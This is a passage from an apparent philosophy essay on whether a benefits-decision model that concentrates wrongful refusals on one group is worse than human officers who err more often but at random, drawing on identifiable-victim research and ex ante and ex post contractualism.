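Recruiters can make lasting mistakes too, as their reaction to accents suggests, so an employer would have to check whether the model's mistakes are more persistent. Pymetrics reuses old game results, so one bad performance could hurt an applicant through most of a year's job search, but not necessarily into the next year. Whether the benefits model keeps refusing the same people depends on what the badly served group has in common. If they have all recently moved house, most of the people wrongly refused next year will be different, but if they have a permanent disability, the model could refuse the same 3,000 every time they renew their claims.

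## Are members of a foreseeable group identified victims?

If the benefits model refuses the same disabled people at every renewal, the agency can soon predict who will probably lose their benefits next year. These people then look less like statistical victims and more like the trapped miner, though how closely they resemble him depends on what the agency knows about them. Whether the public would respond to them as it would to the miner is a separate question.

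### Where the distinction came from

Schelling illustrated his distinction with a six-year-old girl who needs an operation costing thousands of dollars to live until Christmas. He expected people to flood the post office with small change for her. But if they read that Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate without a sales tax and slightly more people would die, he thought few would "drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks".

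In his 1968 essay, Schelling then set the girl aside, because the death of a named person involves "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe", and turned to statistical deaths. Banzhaf (2014) writes in *The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life* that Schelling hoped to escape the moral difficulties of valuing lives by thinking about risks instead, but that later policy debates show he only added to them.

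Economists still use his approach. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to reduce their risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death, so they value a statistical life at $5 million. Hammitt and Treich's *Statistical vs. identified lives in benefit-cost analysis* points out that this method suits only risk changes that are small and similar for everyone. A switch to the benefits model would meet neither condition, even if the harm at stake were death.

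### How much the agency knows

Hammitt and Treich describe risk as a two-stage lottery. The first stage determines how much risk each person faces, and the second determines whether that person is harmed. While nobody knows the result of the first stage, everyone seems to face the same risk and the victims are statistical. The victims become identified once people know that result, if it shows that the risks differ greatly.

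The same 6,000 wrongful refusals can therefore look more or less statistical, depending on what the agency has found out.

| What the agency knows | Whom it can point to | Their risk of wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's overall error rate | All 100,000 claimants | 6% |
| The error rate for the badly served group | 5,000 claimants | 60% |
| The model's answer on every file | 6,000 claimants, half of them in the group | 100% |

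The agency could get the information in the last row because a fixed model always gives the same answer for the same file. The agency could run every file through the model before sending out any decisions, then list the people about to lose their money. In the example, everyone on the list would be a victim. A real agency, however, would know whom the model was going to refuse, but not which refusals were mistakes.

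No agency could print such a list for its officers. If their errors depend on who picks up the file and how tired she is, there is no fact yet about whom they will refuse. The same problem makes it impossible to name the people who gain from the switch. The model pays about 9,400 claimants whom the officers would have refused, but even a perfect investigation could not identify them, because no officer decided their claims and nothing settles what one would have decided. The people who lose are easier to find. Each of the 6,000 claimants whom the model refuses has a refusal letter, and can say that an officer would have paid them nine times out of ten.

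In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) describe a similar imbalance in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement. Opponents could name workers who would lose their jobs, while supporters could point only to additional jobs for unknown people.

The 5,000 members of the group are identified as people at risk, but not yet as victims, since the model will pay 2,000 of them. A 60% risk is probably high enough to count them as identified victims if the agency can list them. An agency that records addresses can list everyone who recently moved house, but it probably can't list everyone who has trouble understanding official forms, even if tests show that the model serves such people badly. Members of a group that the agency can describe but not list are closer to statistical victims, as are members of a group whose risk is only slightly above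 average, even if the agency has all their names.

### Can knowledge change the value of a policy?

Finding out who is at risk can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis, even though it doesn't change how many people come to harm. Hammitt and Treich show this with two people who care about money only if they survive. Suppose each has $100,000, and a project would give each of them another $50,000 but expose one to a 60% risk of death and the other to none. Without the project, both would be certain to live through the year.

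If neither knows who is in danger, each faces a 30% risk and would accept it for about $43,000, so the project passes. If they do know, the one in danger wants $150,000 and the other needs no compensation. The average rises to $75,000 and the project fails, even though their average expected welfare is the same in both cases. In 1978, the philosopher John Broome described an extreme version in which a person certain to die might reject any sum.

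The compensation people want for a risk of death rises faster than the risk because they can't spend the money if they die. Someone whose benefit claim is wrongly refused can still spend money. If the benefit is $1,000, a risk-neutral person would want $600 to accept a 60% risk of refusal and $60 to accept a 6% risk. The total for all claimants is then the same whether or not they know who belongs to the group. This kind of cost-benefit analysis therefore gives no reason to treat the group's losses as larger.

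Even for deaths, the effect can go the other way. Hammitt and Treich find that knowing who is at risk makes a dangerous project look better if economists ask how much people would pay to prevent it, instead of how much compensation they would want to accept it. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis doesn't consistently favour identified people, and look to psychology and politics to explain why the public seems to.

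### Why might people care more?

Identified victims usually differ from statistical ones in several ways at once. Their stories are vivid, they are certain to die without help, and the accident has often already happened. They also make up the whole group at risk. When a plane crash kills all 120 people on board, the group at risk is those 120 people, whereas before the crash they were 120 expected deaths among the millions who fly.

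Jenni and Loewenstein tested these four explanations separately. In their first study, 86 people rated the importance of various rescues and safety measures one at a time, while another 41 compared them in pairs. Only the share of the group at risk made a consistent difference. Among the raters, 51% gave more importance to saving 25 out of 25 people killed at one road interchange than to saving 25 out of 50,000 killed nationwide, and 15% did the opposite. Most people who expressed a preference when comparing the two directly also chose the interchange.

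Participants who gave ratings also cared more about ten certain deaths than about ten expected deaths, but this preference largely disappeared among other participants who compared the two directly. Describing the victim vividly made no difference.

The second study, of 121 visitors to Pittsburgh's airport, again found some evidence that the share of people at risk who are saved matters. Participants gave a higher priority to preventing two of the four deaths at an intersection than two of the 1,700 deaths on the state's roads, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p < 0.06). Jenni and Loewenstein also acknowledge that saving 25 out of 25 people may simply have sounded more effective.

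If people do sympathize more when a larger share of a group is at risk, they should sympathize strongly with the benefits group, because the model refuses 3,000 of its 5,000 members. But those 3,000 are also 12% of the ethnic minority of 25,000 that the group might belong to, and 3% of all claimants. An agency could make the harm seem smaller by reporting it as a share of a larger population. For this reason, Jenni and Loewenstein doubt that the share should usually influence policy. They suggest that a disease that kills everyone in a susceptible tenth of the population is no worse than one that kills a tenth of a population in which everyone is susceptible. They allow a possible exception for groups defined by where they live or by a sensitive demographic characteristic, which could cover many of the groups that a model serves badly.

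### Chosen, but not named

A victim's name or photograph reveals details that may themselves arouse sympathy. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by changing only whether the victim had already been chosen. They gave 76 students $10 each in tokens, and half then lost the money in a draw. Each student who kept the money could share it with one who had lost it, known only by a number. Some drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards.

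Those who had already drawn a number gave $3.42 on average, compared with $2.12 for the others. The difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by psychologists' standards. Nearly the same share of each group gave something, so drawing a number first affected how much people gave more than whether they gave.

A second experiment used a real charity, Habitat for Humanity, which builds homes for families in need. In public places around Pittsburgh, 234 people earned $5 for completing a survey, then read a letter asking them to donate some of the money. The letter described four families and said the charity either had already chosen one of them or would choose one later. Donations averaged $2.93 when the charity had already chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

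The model and the officers differ in the same way. Once the claims are in, the model's answers are settled even if nobody has looked at them, while the officers' errors are still undetermined. If people reacted as they did in these experiments, they would care more about the model's victims. But the experimenters told participants that the choice had been made, and few people are likely to think of a computer program's victims as already determined before anybody has received a letter.

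### One child or eight

Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The “Identified Victim” Effect*, tested whether people also give more to groups when the members are identified. They asked 247 students in Jerusalem how much they would give towards a drug to save either one sick child or eight. The drug cost the same in both cases, and either all eight children would receive it or none would. The table shows the average offer in shekels.

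| What the students learned | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and photograph | 84 | 43 |

Full identification nearly doubled offers for one child but made no difference for a group of eight, even though the photographs showed the same children. When 78 other students could give real money, they gave an average of 6.37 shekels to one identified child and 3.22 to an identified group.

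Learning a child's age did not increase offers either. An age describes a category of people without singling anyone out, like descriptions of the groups that models serve badly, such as people over 45 or people who recently moved.

In 2019, other researchers tried to reproduce part of this work with 1,835 American adults. Identifying the children made no difference, whether there was one child or eight. The test may have been less sensitive, because the donations were hypothetical and capped at $5, and many participants chose the maximum. But participants offered less to children described as Russian than to those described as American or given no identifying details. So learning which group victims belong to can reduce sympathy for them if it marks them as outsiders.

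### How strong is the effect?

These experiments tested different things, though they are often cited as evidence of one *identifiable victim effect*. Deborah Small told Social Science Bites that researchers sometimes compare one victim with many and sometimes compare a pictured victim with statistics. She called the token experiment perhaps the cleanest test, but also the furthest from real life.

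Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found a small average correlation, 0.05, between identification and helping. With that correlation, if half of the participants saw an identified victim and half a statistical one, about 52.5% of the first group would give more than the median amount, compared with 47.5% of the second. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims or under favourable conditions: a photograph of a child in poverty, little responsibility on the victim's part, and a request for money.

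Even this may be an overestimate. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies, allowing for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and estimated a correlation of 0.002. *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that their statistical method can pull estimates of real effects towards zero.

Direct replications don't depend on that method, and they also cast doubt on the effect. Maier and colleagues tried to replicate a well-known 2007 experiment that compared donations to identifiable and statistical victims. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a register of replications, records that they found no effect, and that their margin of error ruled out any effect that explained more than 0.3% of the variation in responses. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports that the effect did not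 appear in field experiments either.

*Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples and 13,259 participants, found that people tended to be less willing to help when there were more victims.

The group in the benefits example therefore has little reason to count on public sympathy. It has thousands of members and no single face or story, and the public may see them as outsiders. If the identifiable victim effect is limited to single, vividly presented people, or isn't real at all, a list of 5,000 names will not move people more than a statistic would.

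Political pressure could still help. Hammitt and Treich suggest that small groups with a lot at stake may lobby more effectively than a large public with little at stake. Disabled claimants may already have an organisation that can lobby for them. People the model refuses because of an unusual combination of circumstances may never learn that they have anything in common.

One member's story might also bring attention to the rest of the group. When 18-month-old Jessica McClure was trapped in a Texas well for 58 hours in 1987, the public sent her family over $700,000. But donations to one person don't necessarily help others in the same danger, and a journalist looking for a sympathetic claimant may choose an atypical member of the group.

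### When a machine makes the mistake

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) found that participants were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by sex in hiring than when a person did, mainly because they were less likely to think prejudice had motivated it. They were also less inclined to hold the company legally liable.

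If the same is true of benefits, replacing biased officers with an equally biased model could reduce public anger without reducing the harm. The applicants in these experiments lost the same opportunity either way. A lack of prejudice may be a reason to blame the decision-maker less, but the company still chose the algorithm and could have tested it.

Distrust, by contrast, spreads more easily from machines than from people. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people are quicker to generalise from one government AI system's mistake to another system than from one official's mistake to another official. They see AI systems as more alike than they see people.

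The researchers call this overgeneralising, but under a monoculture it can be a sensible inference. If two benefit offices use the same model, a failure in one is strong evidence that the other will fail too. Even rival systems tend to fail on the same cases. People may make the opposite mistake about human officials and treat one officer's prejudice as a personal failing when her colleagues share it. Still, a general distrust of AI does not draw attention to the particular group that a model serves badly.

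### From reactions to reasons

Most of these experiments measured how much of their own money people would give to strangers. A benefits agency differs because it owes the claimants their money and its own decision would put the group at risk. The nearest evidence comes from *Affirmative Action and Other Group Tradeoff Policies* (Ritov and Zamir, 2014), a study of policies that benefit some people and disadvantage others. People were less willing to accept such policies when those who would be disadvantaged were identified.

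Experiments like these can't establish whether people are right to object, but they can weaken the argument that identified victims deserve special protection because nearly everyone feels their claims are stronger. If that feeling depends on a photograph, it is a poor guide to policy. As Jenni and Loewenstein point out, giving priority to familiar victims would let media coverage determine who gets help. If the feeling is too weak to show up in large replications, defenders of the argument can't claim that nearly everyone shares it.

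Jenni and Loewenstein's direct comparisons partly test whether people stand by their reactions. The extra concern for certain deaths faded when people saw both cases together, so it was probably not a principle they would defend. They still preferred to save a larger share of those at risk, which suggests that they endorsed that preference. But people can endorse a mistake even on reflection, and this preference depends on who is counted as being at risk, which is often an arbitrary choice.

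Identified people could have a special claim even if the identifiable victim effect completely failed to replicate. Philosophers who defend such a claim appeal to fairness and to what an agency could justify to each person, and those arguments don't depend on how much strangers donate.

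## Is a concentrated risk harder to justify than a spread one?

Philosophers who ask what an agency could justify to each person often start from *contractualism*, a moral theory developed by T. M. Scanlon. On this theory, an action is right if nobody could reasonably reject the principle behind it, and people may object only on their own behalf. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates the theory with a choice between saving Ann from a terminal illness and sparing other people a mild headache. A utilitarian adds up everyone's wellbeing, and so would let Ann die to prevent enough headaches. A contractualist would always save her, because nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as hers.

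Contractualism is harder to apply when a decision only changes people's chances. The strength of a complaint depends on the risk a person faces beforehand in the ex ante version, whereas in the ex post version it depends on the harm somebody ends up suffering. Scanlon originally defended the ex post version, according to Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. He later changed his mind and credited an early draft of Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the main defence of the ex ante version.

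### Unlucky children and doomed children

Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines, which Rüger sets out as follows.

| | Effect | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg | 0 |
| Vaccine 2 | Gives every child a separate 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed | 1,000 |
| Vaccine 3 | Saves 999,000 children unharmed but is certain to fail 1,000 known children | 1,000 |

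Any contractualist would choose Vaccine 1 over Vaccine 3, because dying is much worse than losing the use of a leg. But contractualists disagree about Vaccines 1 and 2. Some child will almost certainly die with Vaccine 2, and ex post contractualists think that child's complaint outweighs any complaint about a paralysed leg, so they prefer Vaccine 1. Ex ante contractualists prefer Vaccine 2, because they think each child can complain only about a 0.1% risk of death.

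Frick's argument starts with one child, for whom we suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Her expected value is 8 with Vaccine 1 and 9.99 with Vaccine 2, so a guardian who cared only about her would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true for every other child. Whatever happens, the authorities can tell each family that they did what was best for its child, given what they knew. They could not say that to the families of the 1,000 children for whom Vaccine 3 was certain to fail.

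Vaccines 2 and 3 have the same expected number of deaths, so anyone who prefers Vaccine 2 must think the distribution of risk matters. The benefits officers resemble Vaccine 2 because they put every claimant at the same risk. The model is more like Vaccine 3, but members of the badly served group still have a 40% chance of being paid, and the model makes fewer mistakes overall.

### Fifty points against seven

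If the benefit is worth $1,000, switching to the model costs each of the 5,000 group members $500 on average, because their risk of wrongful refusal rises by 50 percentage points. Each of the other 95,000 claimants gains about $68 on average. An ex ante contractualist compares these amounts one person at a time. A group member's complaint against the model is much stronger than any other claimant's complaint against the officers, so the contractualist would conclude that the agency should keep the officers, even though they wrongly refuse 4,000 more people than the model does.

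It makes no difference which system came first. If the agency already used the model and was thinking of bringing back the officers, each outsider would stand to lose $68 and each group member to gain $500, so the officers would still be the better choice.

The total number of errors makes little difference either. Suppose an improved model refused 21% of the group and nobody else, making 1,050 mistakes instead of the officers' 10,000. Each group member's risk would rise by 11 points, while everyone else's would fall by only 10, so a strict ex ante contractualist would still have to keep the officers.

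Frick doesn't go that far. In his version of the trapped-miner case, the money could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would still rescue the trapped man, because no other miner has nearly as strong a complaint. But with 1,000 other miners, the rescue would mean about 20 more deaths, and Frick would let the trapped man die at some number like that, though he doesn't say exactly which. He concludes that contractualism is only part of morality and that overall wellbeing also counts. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could make the same concession whenever their theory leads to an unwelcome conclusion, and that a theory with so many exceptions is of little use.

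Another objection to the ex ante version, made in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, is that it can't explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. In the benefits example, the switch cut the risk of a wrongful refusal from 10% to about 3% for someone outside the group, so she had no ex ante complaint about it. But if the model wrongly refused her and she lost her home as a result, most people would think the agency owed her something.

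This conflict arises only if the agency must use one system for everybody. If it could keep the officers for the group and use the model for everyone else, it would make about 3,500 mistakes without raising anyone's risk.

### Ten thousand victims or six thousand

An ex post contractualist would reply that a wrongful refusal is just as bad for its victim whatever the odds were beforehand. In *Risking Life and Limb*, Otsuka argues that we should discount a complaint by the chance that someone will suffer the harm, not by any particular person's chance of suffering it. In the benefits example, someone is practically certain to be wrongly refused under either system, so the strongest complaints are equal. Scanlon lets the number of victims break such ties, though other philosophers dispute his argument for this. If numbers do break the tie, the agency should choose the model, which wrongly refuses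 6,000 people instead of 10,000.

The model also pays about 9,400 people whom the officers would have refused. Each of them receives the whole benefit, so describing their gain as "seven points each" understates it.

However, nobody can identify these people. In *One-by-One*, Steuwer (2020) cites the philosopher Caspar Hare's 2012 work on "merely statistical people" for the point that there may be no fact about what an outcome would have been if chance had decided it.

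Steuwer thinks this matters morally. He imagines the US president explaining a dangerous policy to the Californian it will kill. The president could address her by name, or as "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" if a particular gene makes the policy deadly. That phrase already refers to one person, even if nobody knows who she is. But if pure chance will determine who dies, "the Californian who is going to die" does not yet refer to anyone. Steuwer concludes that a justification addressed to that person is addressed to nobody in particular, so it cannot be what contractualists mean by justifying a policy to each person.

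Otsuka disagrees. He holds that the case for preventing the greater harm is hardly weaker if there is no fact about who the victim would be. Steuwer also cites the philosopher Norman Daniels for the idea that statistical people are real people whose claims deserve respect.

Francis (2024) raises a related objection to the ex post version in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. Suppose 99 million people must each hold one of 100 million lottery tickets, and whoever holds the ticket drawn will die. There is a 99% chance that somebody will die, but each person's risk is only one in 100 million. If Bill were the only person in the lottery, it would be acceptable to let him run that risk to spare millions of others a broken finger. An ex post contractualist must say that this becomes wrong when 99 million people take part, even though neither Bill's own situation nor anyone else's has changed.

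Ex post answers can even depend on how many people the deciding office serves. Steuwer imagines polluted water that will make every Californian lose a little finger, and a chemical remedy that gives each of them a separate one-in-40-million risk of death. Across the state's 40 million people, somebody will probably die. In Santa Barbara County, which has about 450,000 residents, the chance of a death is about 1%. An ex post contractualist might forbid the state to use the remedy but allow each county to use it, although every resident would face the same risk. By the same reasoning, the risk of a very rare but disastrous error could make a model unacceptable for national use but acceptable for each of hundreds of small offices.

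### When nobody knows who is in the group

Ex ante contractualists avoid these difficulties, but their answers can depend on what the decision-maker happens to know. Rüger uses a case about a villain to argue that this permits adding up small benefits, which contractualists wanted to avoid.

A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the last box, he will kill Zeta. If he shoots at the other 25, stronger glass will stop the bullets, but flying debris will leave each hostage inside with a slight permanent disfigurement that reduces the value of their life from 10 to 9.5. Every contractualist would save Zeta.

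Now suppose that the boxes are opaque, so each hostage is equally likely to be in the last one. Each hostage's expected value is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the last box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. It is therefore in everyone's ex ante interest to let the person in the last box die. Rüger finds it hard to believe that hiding who is in which box could make this right.

Rüger also objects to letting the number of hostages change the verdict. With 20 hostages in opaque boxes, an ex ante contractualist would save the person in the last box, but with 22 would let that person die, even though the two extra hostages don't make anyone's injury worse. Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating, because each hostage's own prospects change. Rüger thinks it is the kind of aggregation contractualists should reject, since nobody suffers the combined disfigurement of all the others.

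The benefits agency could face the same problem. Suppose tests show that the model serves 5,000 claimants badly, but a database failure means no one can tell which ones. As far as anyone knows, each claimant then faces a 6% risk under the model and a 10% risk under the officers, so the switch is in everyone's ex ante interest. If a technician repaired the database, the members of the group would have a complaint strong enough to rule out the switch.

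The agency might have a reason to keep changing models. Suppose it can choose between two models with equally good records, each of which fails a different unknown group. It adopts one, then learns whom that model fails. For those people, the other model now looks much safer, because anyone could be in the group it fails. It seems an ex ante contractualist would have to recommend switching, although this would only replace one set of victims with another. Rüger makes this argument about two vaccines and calls such a switch an unnecessary second lottery.

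Frick has a partial answer. If identifying the doomed children would be very expensive, he would give the vaccine and tell each family that there are reasonable limits on what the authorities can spend on finding out more. An agency that could cheaply test its model on different groups could not offer this justification, so at least it could not make the model acceptable by refusing to run the test.

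### One identified life or eight hundred statistical ones

Francis argues that ex ante contractualists give far too much priority to identified people. Suppose a lottery will select 800 of eight million New Yorkers to be killed. You can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-10,000 risk, so the standard ex ante view implies that you should save Ted. With a large enough population, it also implies that you should save Ted's hand instead of a trillion lives.

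Frick could appeal to overall wellbeing here, as he does with the 1,000 miners. Francis replies that this appeal would need limits, or enough headaches would again outweigh a death. Once Frick had worked out the right limits, he would have a complete account of how to weigh harms to different people and would no longer need the ex ante complaints.

Francis accepts *partial aggregation*, the view that many smaller harms can together outweigh a serious one if each is serious enough. Many lost limbs can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can. On this view, the benefits example depends on whether a seven-point fall in risk is too trivial to weigh against a 50-point rise. If it isn't, the agency can add up the changes. The model produces 6,500 fewer wrongful refusals among outsiders and 2,500 more in the group, so the total favours the model.

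Francis proposes that a small risk of a serious harm always counts against the certainty of that same harm. Whether a person's claim counts depends on how bad the harm could be for them, not on how likely it is. Each outsider could be wrongly refused, the same harm the group members fear, so the outsiders' claims count. Francis's proposal therefore favours the model.

An awkward consequence of the proposal is that Francis would let one randomly chosen Californian die to spare everyone in Texas a migraine, provided enough Texans would otherwise suffer. In defence, he points out that making in-flight entertainment systems causes air pollution, which he roughly estimates might kill between 100 and 330 people a year. Few people think that airlines must therefore remove the screens. People would be more likely to think so if the victims were a few known people with a rare allergy.

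### Deciding as if you knew

Other critics reject the step in Frick's argument from one child to many. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, imagine that Adam and Bill, both aged ten, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight, a life worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is 1. The second would give one boy full sight and leave the other severely impaired, at 0.65, and each boy is equally likely to get full sight. Each boy's expected value is 0.825 with the second medicine, so a guardian who knew no more than Teresa would choose it.

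But Teresa knows that two fully informed guardians would disagree, because one of the boys will do badly. She also thinks that helping the worse-off boy matters more than giving the other one perfect sight, so if she knew which boy it was, she would choose the safe medicine in either case. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now. Their principle is that if you know you would prefer the same option whatever the missing facts were, you should prefer it without knowing them.

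Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply this reasoning to a 2009 decision by a US task force, which recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the benefits. But screening would have greatly helped some women with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think officials should give these women extra weight even though nobody can yet identify them, and should consider paying for better tests so that screening no longer burdens the others.

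The principle doesn't apply when only one person's interests are at stake, so it doesn't affect Frick's argument about a single child. But in the benefits example, it seems to support the model. With full information, the agency would see a list of 10,000 people whom the officers would refuse and a list of 6,000 whom the model would refuse. If every refusal is equally bad, the agency would prefer the shorter list, whoever was on it.

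Full information would also show who the victims were, which could change that answer. A refusal might do more damage to members of the group, perhaps because they are disabled and have no other income. If it harmed them more than 2.6 times as much as it harmed other people, the officers would be the better choice, but the reason would be the greater harm, not the concentration of risk.

Fairness could also matter. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve allow that a bad outcome may be less unfair if the person had an equal chance of a good one, though they don't decide whether this is true. If it is, being refused after a 90% chance of payment is less unfair than after a 40% chance, and a fully informed agency would take this into account. But their example concerns a benefit that only one boy can have, and equal chances may be worth less when every claimant should have been paid.

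### How finely should the agency describe people?

So far, the group members' complaint has rested on their 60% risk. But *The ex ante pareto principle* (Mahtani, 2017) argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we describe them.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* illustrates the problem with an example. A doctor, Penelope, has one dose of medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. She knows that their surnames are Smith and Jones, and that Ms Smith has arrived and Ms Jones is late, but not which of them is Alice. A full dose is worth 10 to either patient, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. If Penelope gives the full dose to whoever came first, Alice and Belinda each have an expected value of 5, so both would seem to prefer this to sharing. But Ms Smith gets 10 and Ms Jones gets 0, so Ms Jones, who is either Alice or Belinda, would rather share.

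The benefits agency could use the same trick to dismiss the group's complaint. Suppose it secretly gives each claimant a random number from 1 to 100,000. The holder of any given number, whoever that is, faces a 10% risk under the officers and a 6% risk under the model. Every claimant therefore gains from the switch when described by number, even though 5,000 of them lose badly when described as members of the group.

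If a policy only had to benefit everyone under at least one description, almost any policy that raised total expected wellbeing would pass, and ex ante contractualism would turn into utilitarianism. *Frege’s Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* proves this and recommends a stricter test, in which a policy counts as better for everyone only if it is better for everyone under every description.

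A very fine description causes the opposite problem. Once the claims are in, the model's 6,000 victims are already certain to be refused. If we describe them as "the claimants whom the model will refuse", switching to the model raises their risk from 10% to 100%, while everyone else's falls by only 10 points. Even a model that made one mistake in 100,000 claims would raise one person's risk by 90 points. A strict ex ante contractualist could therefore never justify replacing randomly erring officers with a fixed model unless the model was perfect.

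The group also no longer stands out once claimants are described by whether the model will refuse them. The 3,000 victims outside the group are just as certain to be refused as the 3,000 inside it, and the group's other 2,000 members gain from the switch. Someone who objects to the model because of its effect on the group therefore has to describe people more specifically than "claimant" but less specifically than "claimant whom the model will refuse".

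If any list of names could count as a group, a critic could easily find one that the model fails often, even if its 6,000 errors were scattered at random. The critic could pick 3,000 of the victims, add 2,000 people who were paid, and report that the model fails 60% of this "group". Requiring that somebody could have described the group before deployment rules out such lists, but it still leaves many possible groups, such as disabled claimants, disabled claimants over 60, or disabled claimants over 60 who have recently moved.

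### Whose knowledge counts?

Frick would describe people according to what the decision-maker can find out with reasonable effort. For a fixed model, this tends towards the most detailed description, because the agency can easily run every file through the model in advance, though that would not show which refusals were mistakes.

Francis suggests using the risk that people would assign to themselves, as long as they and the decision-maker have the same information. If the agency has published its test results, a disabled claimant who knows that the model works badly for disabled people will put her own risk at 60%. This gives the group's complaint the strength it intuitively seems to have. But the suggestion doesn't apply if the agency knows more than the claimants, because it has already run their files or has kept the results to itself, and Francis leaves such cases open.

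Steuwer thinks it should not matter whether anyone knows who will be harmed. Contractualists ask whether a policy is justifiable to a person, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can find her and explain it to her. He takes from Hare's 2016 work the idea that we identify people by knowing enough personal details about them, but he considers such details morally irrelevant. He cares about whether a person's fate is already fixed. If a gene makes a vaccine certain to kill someone, she is doomed even if no test can find her. If a random mutation will determine who dies, the victim is merely unlucky, because she had a real chance of escaping.

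On this view, the model's victims are doomed to be refused once they submit their claims, while the officers' victims are merely unlucky, if the officers' errors really depend on chance. The view also implies that it would be better for a model to refuse a random 6% of claims than a fixed 6%, even though just as many people would lose their money. Steuwer denies that real chance requires the laws of physics to be random. A coin toss involves real chance in the sense that matters for our choices, because nobody can choose to toss a coin with exactly the force that makes it land heads.

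He supports the distinction with a story from the Second World War, told by Anatol Rapoport, who could not vouch for its truth. At an Allied air base in the Pacific, only one pilot in four survived their missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would have carried more bombs and too little fuel to return, and the other half would not have flown. Out of every 100 pilots, 50 would have died instead of 75, but the base rejected the plan. Like the benefits model, the plan would have reduced total harm by concentrating it.

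Steuwer discusses a different explanation from the philosopher Nir Eyal. The commanders would have killed the pilots themselves under the alternative plan, whereas the enemy killed them under the existing one. Steuwer replies that if saboteurs had drained the fuel and the commanders could still call the planes back, letting them go would be just as wrong. If Eyal is right, the story gives little support to the benefits group's complaint, because the agency itself makes the wrongful refusals under both systems.

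Eyal also defends the reasoning attributed to Winston Churchill in a now discredited story about the bombing of Coventry. In the story, Churchill knew of the raid in advance but let it happen, because preventing it would have revealed secret intelligence and led to more deaths in the end. Many people thought this would have been terrible. Steuwer's explanation is that letting the raid happen would have doomed the people of Coventry to reduce other people's risks.

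Whether the pilots' plan is justifiable may also depend on when the risk is assessed. If the base had drawn lots to decide who would fly, the plan would have reduced each pilot's risk of death from 75% to 50% before the draw. But Frick and Steuwer both require every later step to be justifiable to each person too, so the draw would not justify sending the losers to certain death. Likewise, a benefits agency couldn't defend its model by saying that anyone might have become disabled, because by the time it refuses a claim, some people are already disabled and others are not.

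### Which premise has to go?

Three plausible claims conflict in the benefits example:

- The agency must compare people's complaints one at a time, without adding them up.
- The strength of a person's complaint depends on that person's own risk.
- The agency should prefer 6,000 wrongful refusals to 10,000 if they are all equally bad.

The first two claims together favour the officers and the third favours the model, so no one can consistently hold all three. A strict ex ante contractualist gives up the third and must accept almost any number of extra refusals to spare each member of the group a larger risk. Otsuka gives up the second. He can choose the model, but he must explain how a strong complaint can exist when nobody in particular faces a large risk. Francis gives up the first and adds up many people's small reductions in risk, so he must explain why this is acceptable when adding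 up headaches is not.

Frick keeps the first two claims within contractualism but allows other moral reasons to override them. He therefore doesn't have to favor the officers in this case, but his view doesn't settle the case either, because it has no rule for when the numbers are large enough.

Each of these options has a drawback. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma for contractualists. If they allow ex post objections, they can hardly justify the risks created by most public policy. If they look only at expected outcomes, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* (2011) goes further and argues that we can regulate everyday risks only by trading some people's interests against others', taking into account how many people are on each side.

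The improved model that makes 1,050 mistakes is a good reason not to treat the group's complaint as a veto. Few people would accept nearly 9,000 extra wrongful refusals to spare group members an 11-point rise in risk. But concentration may still matter. Someone can accept that model and still reject the one in the main example, which raises the group's risk to 60% and avoids only 4,000 mistakes.

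In 2012, Daniels argued that reasonable people can disagree about how much priority identified victims should have. If he is right, how the agency decides matters as well as what it decides. A simple vote would be a poor method, because the 95,000 claimants who each gain a little would outvote the 5,000 who stand to lose.

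## Is it a distinct wrong to be failed by every decider?

Contractualists mainly disagree about how to distribute the risk of a single decision. But people apply for jobs or renew their benefits many times, and the same model may evaluate them each time. Hedden and Raghavan recount the case of Kyle Behm, from Cathy O'Neil's 2016 book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. After employers repeatedly rejected him, Behm learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently detected his mental health condition and lowered his score because of it.

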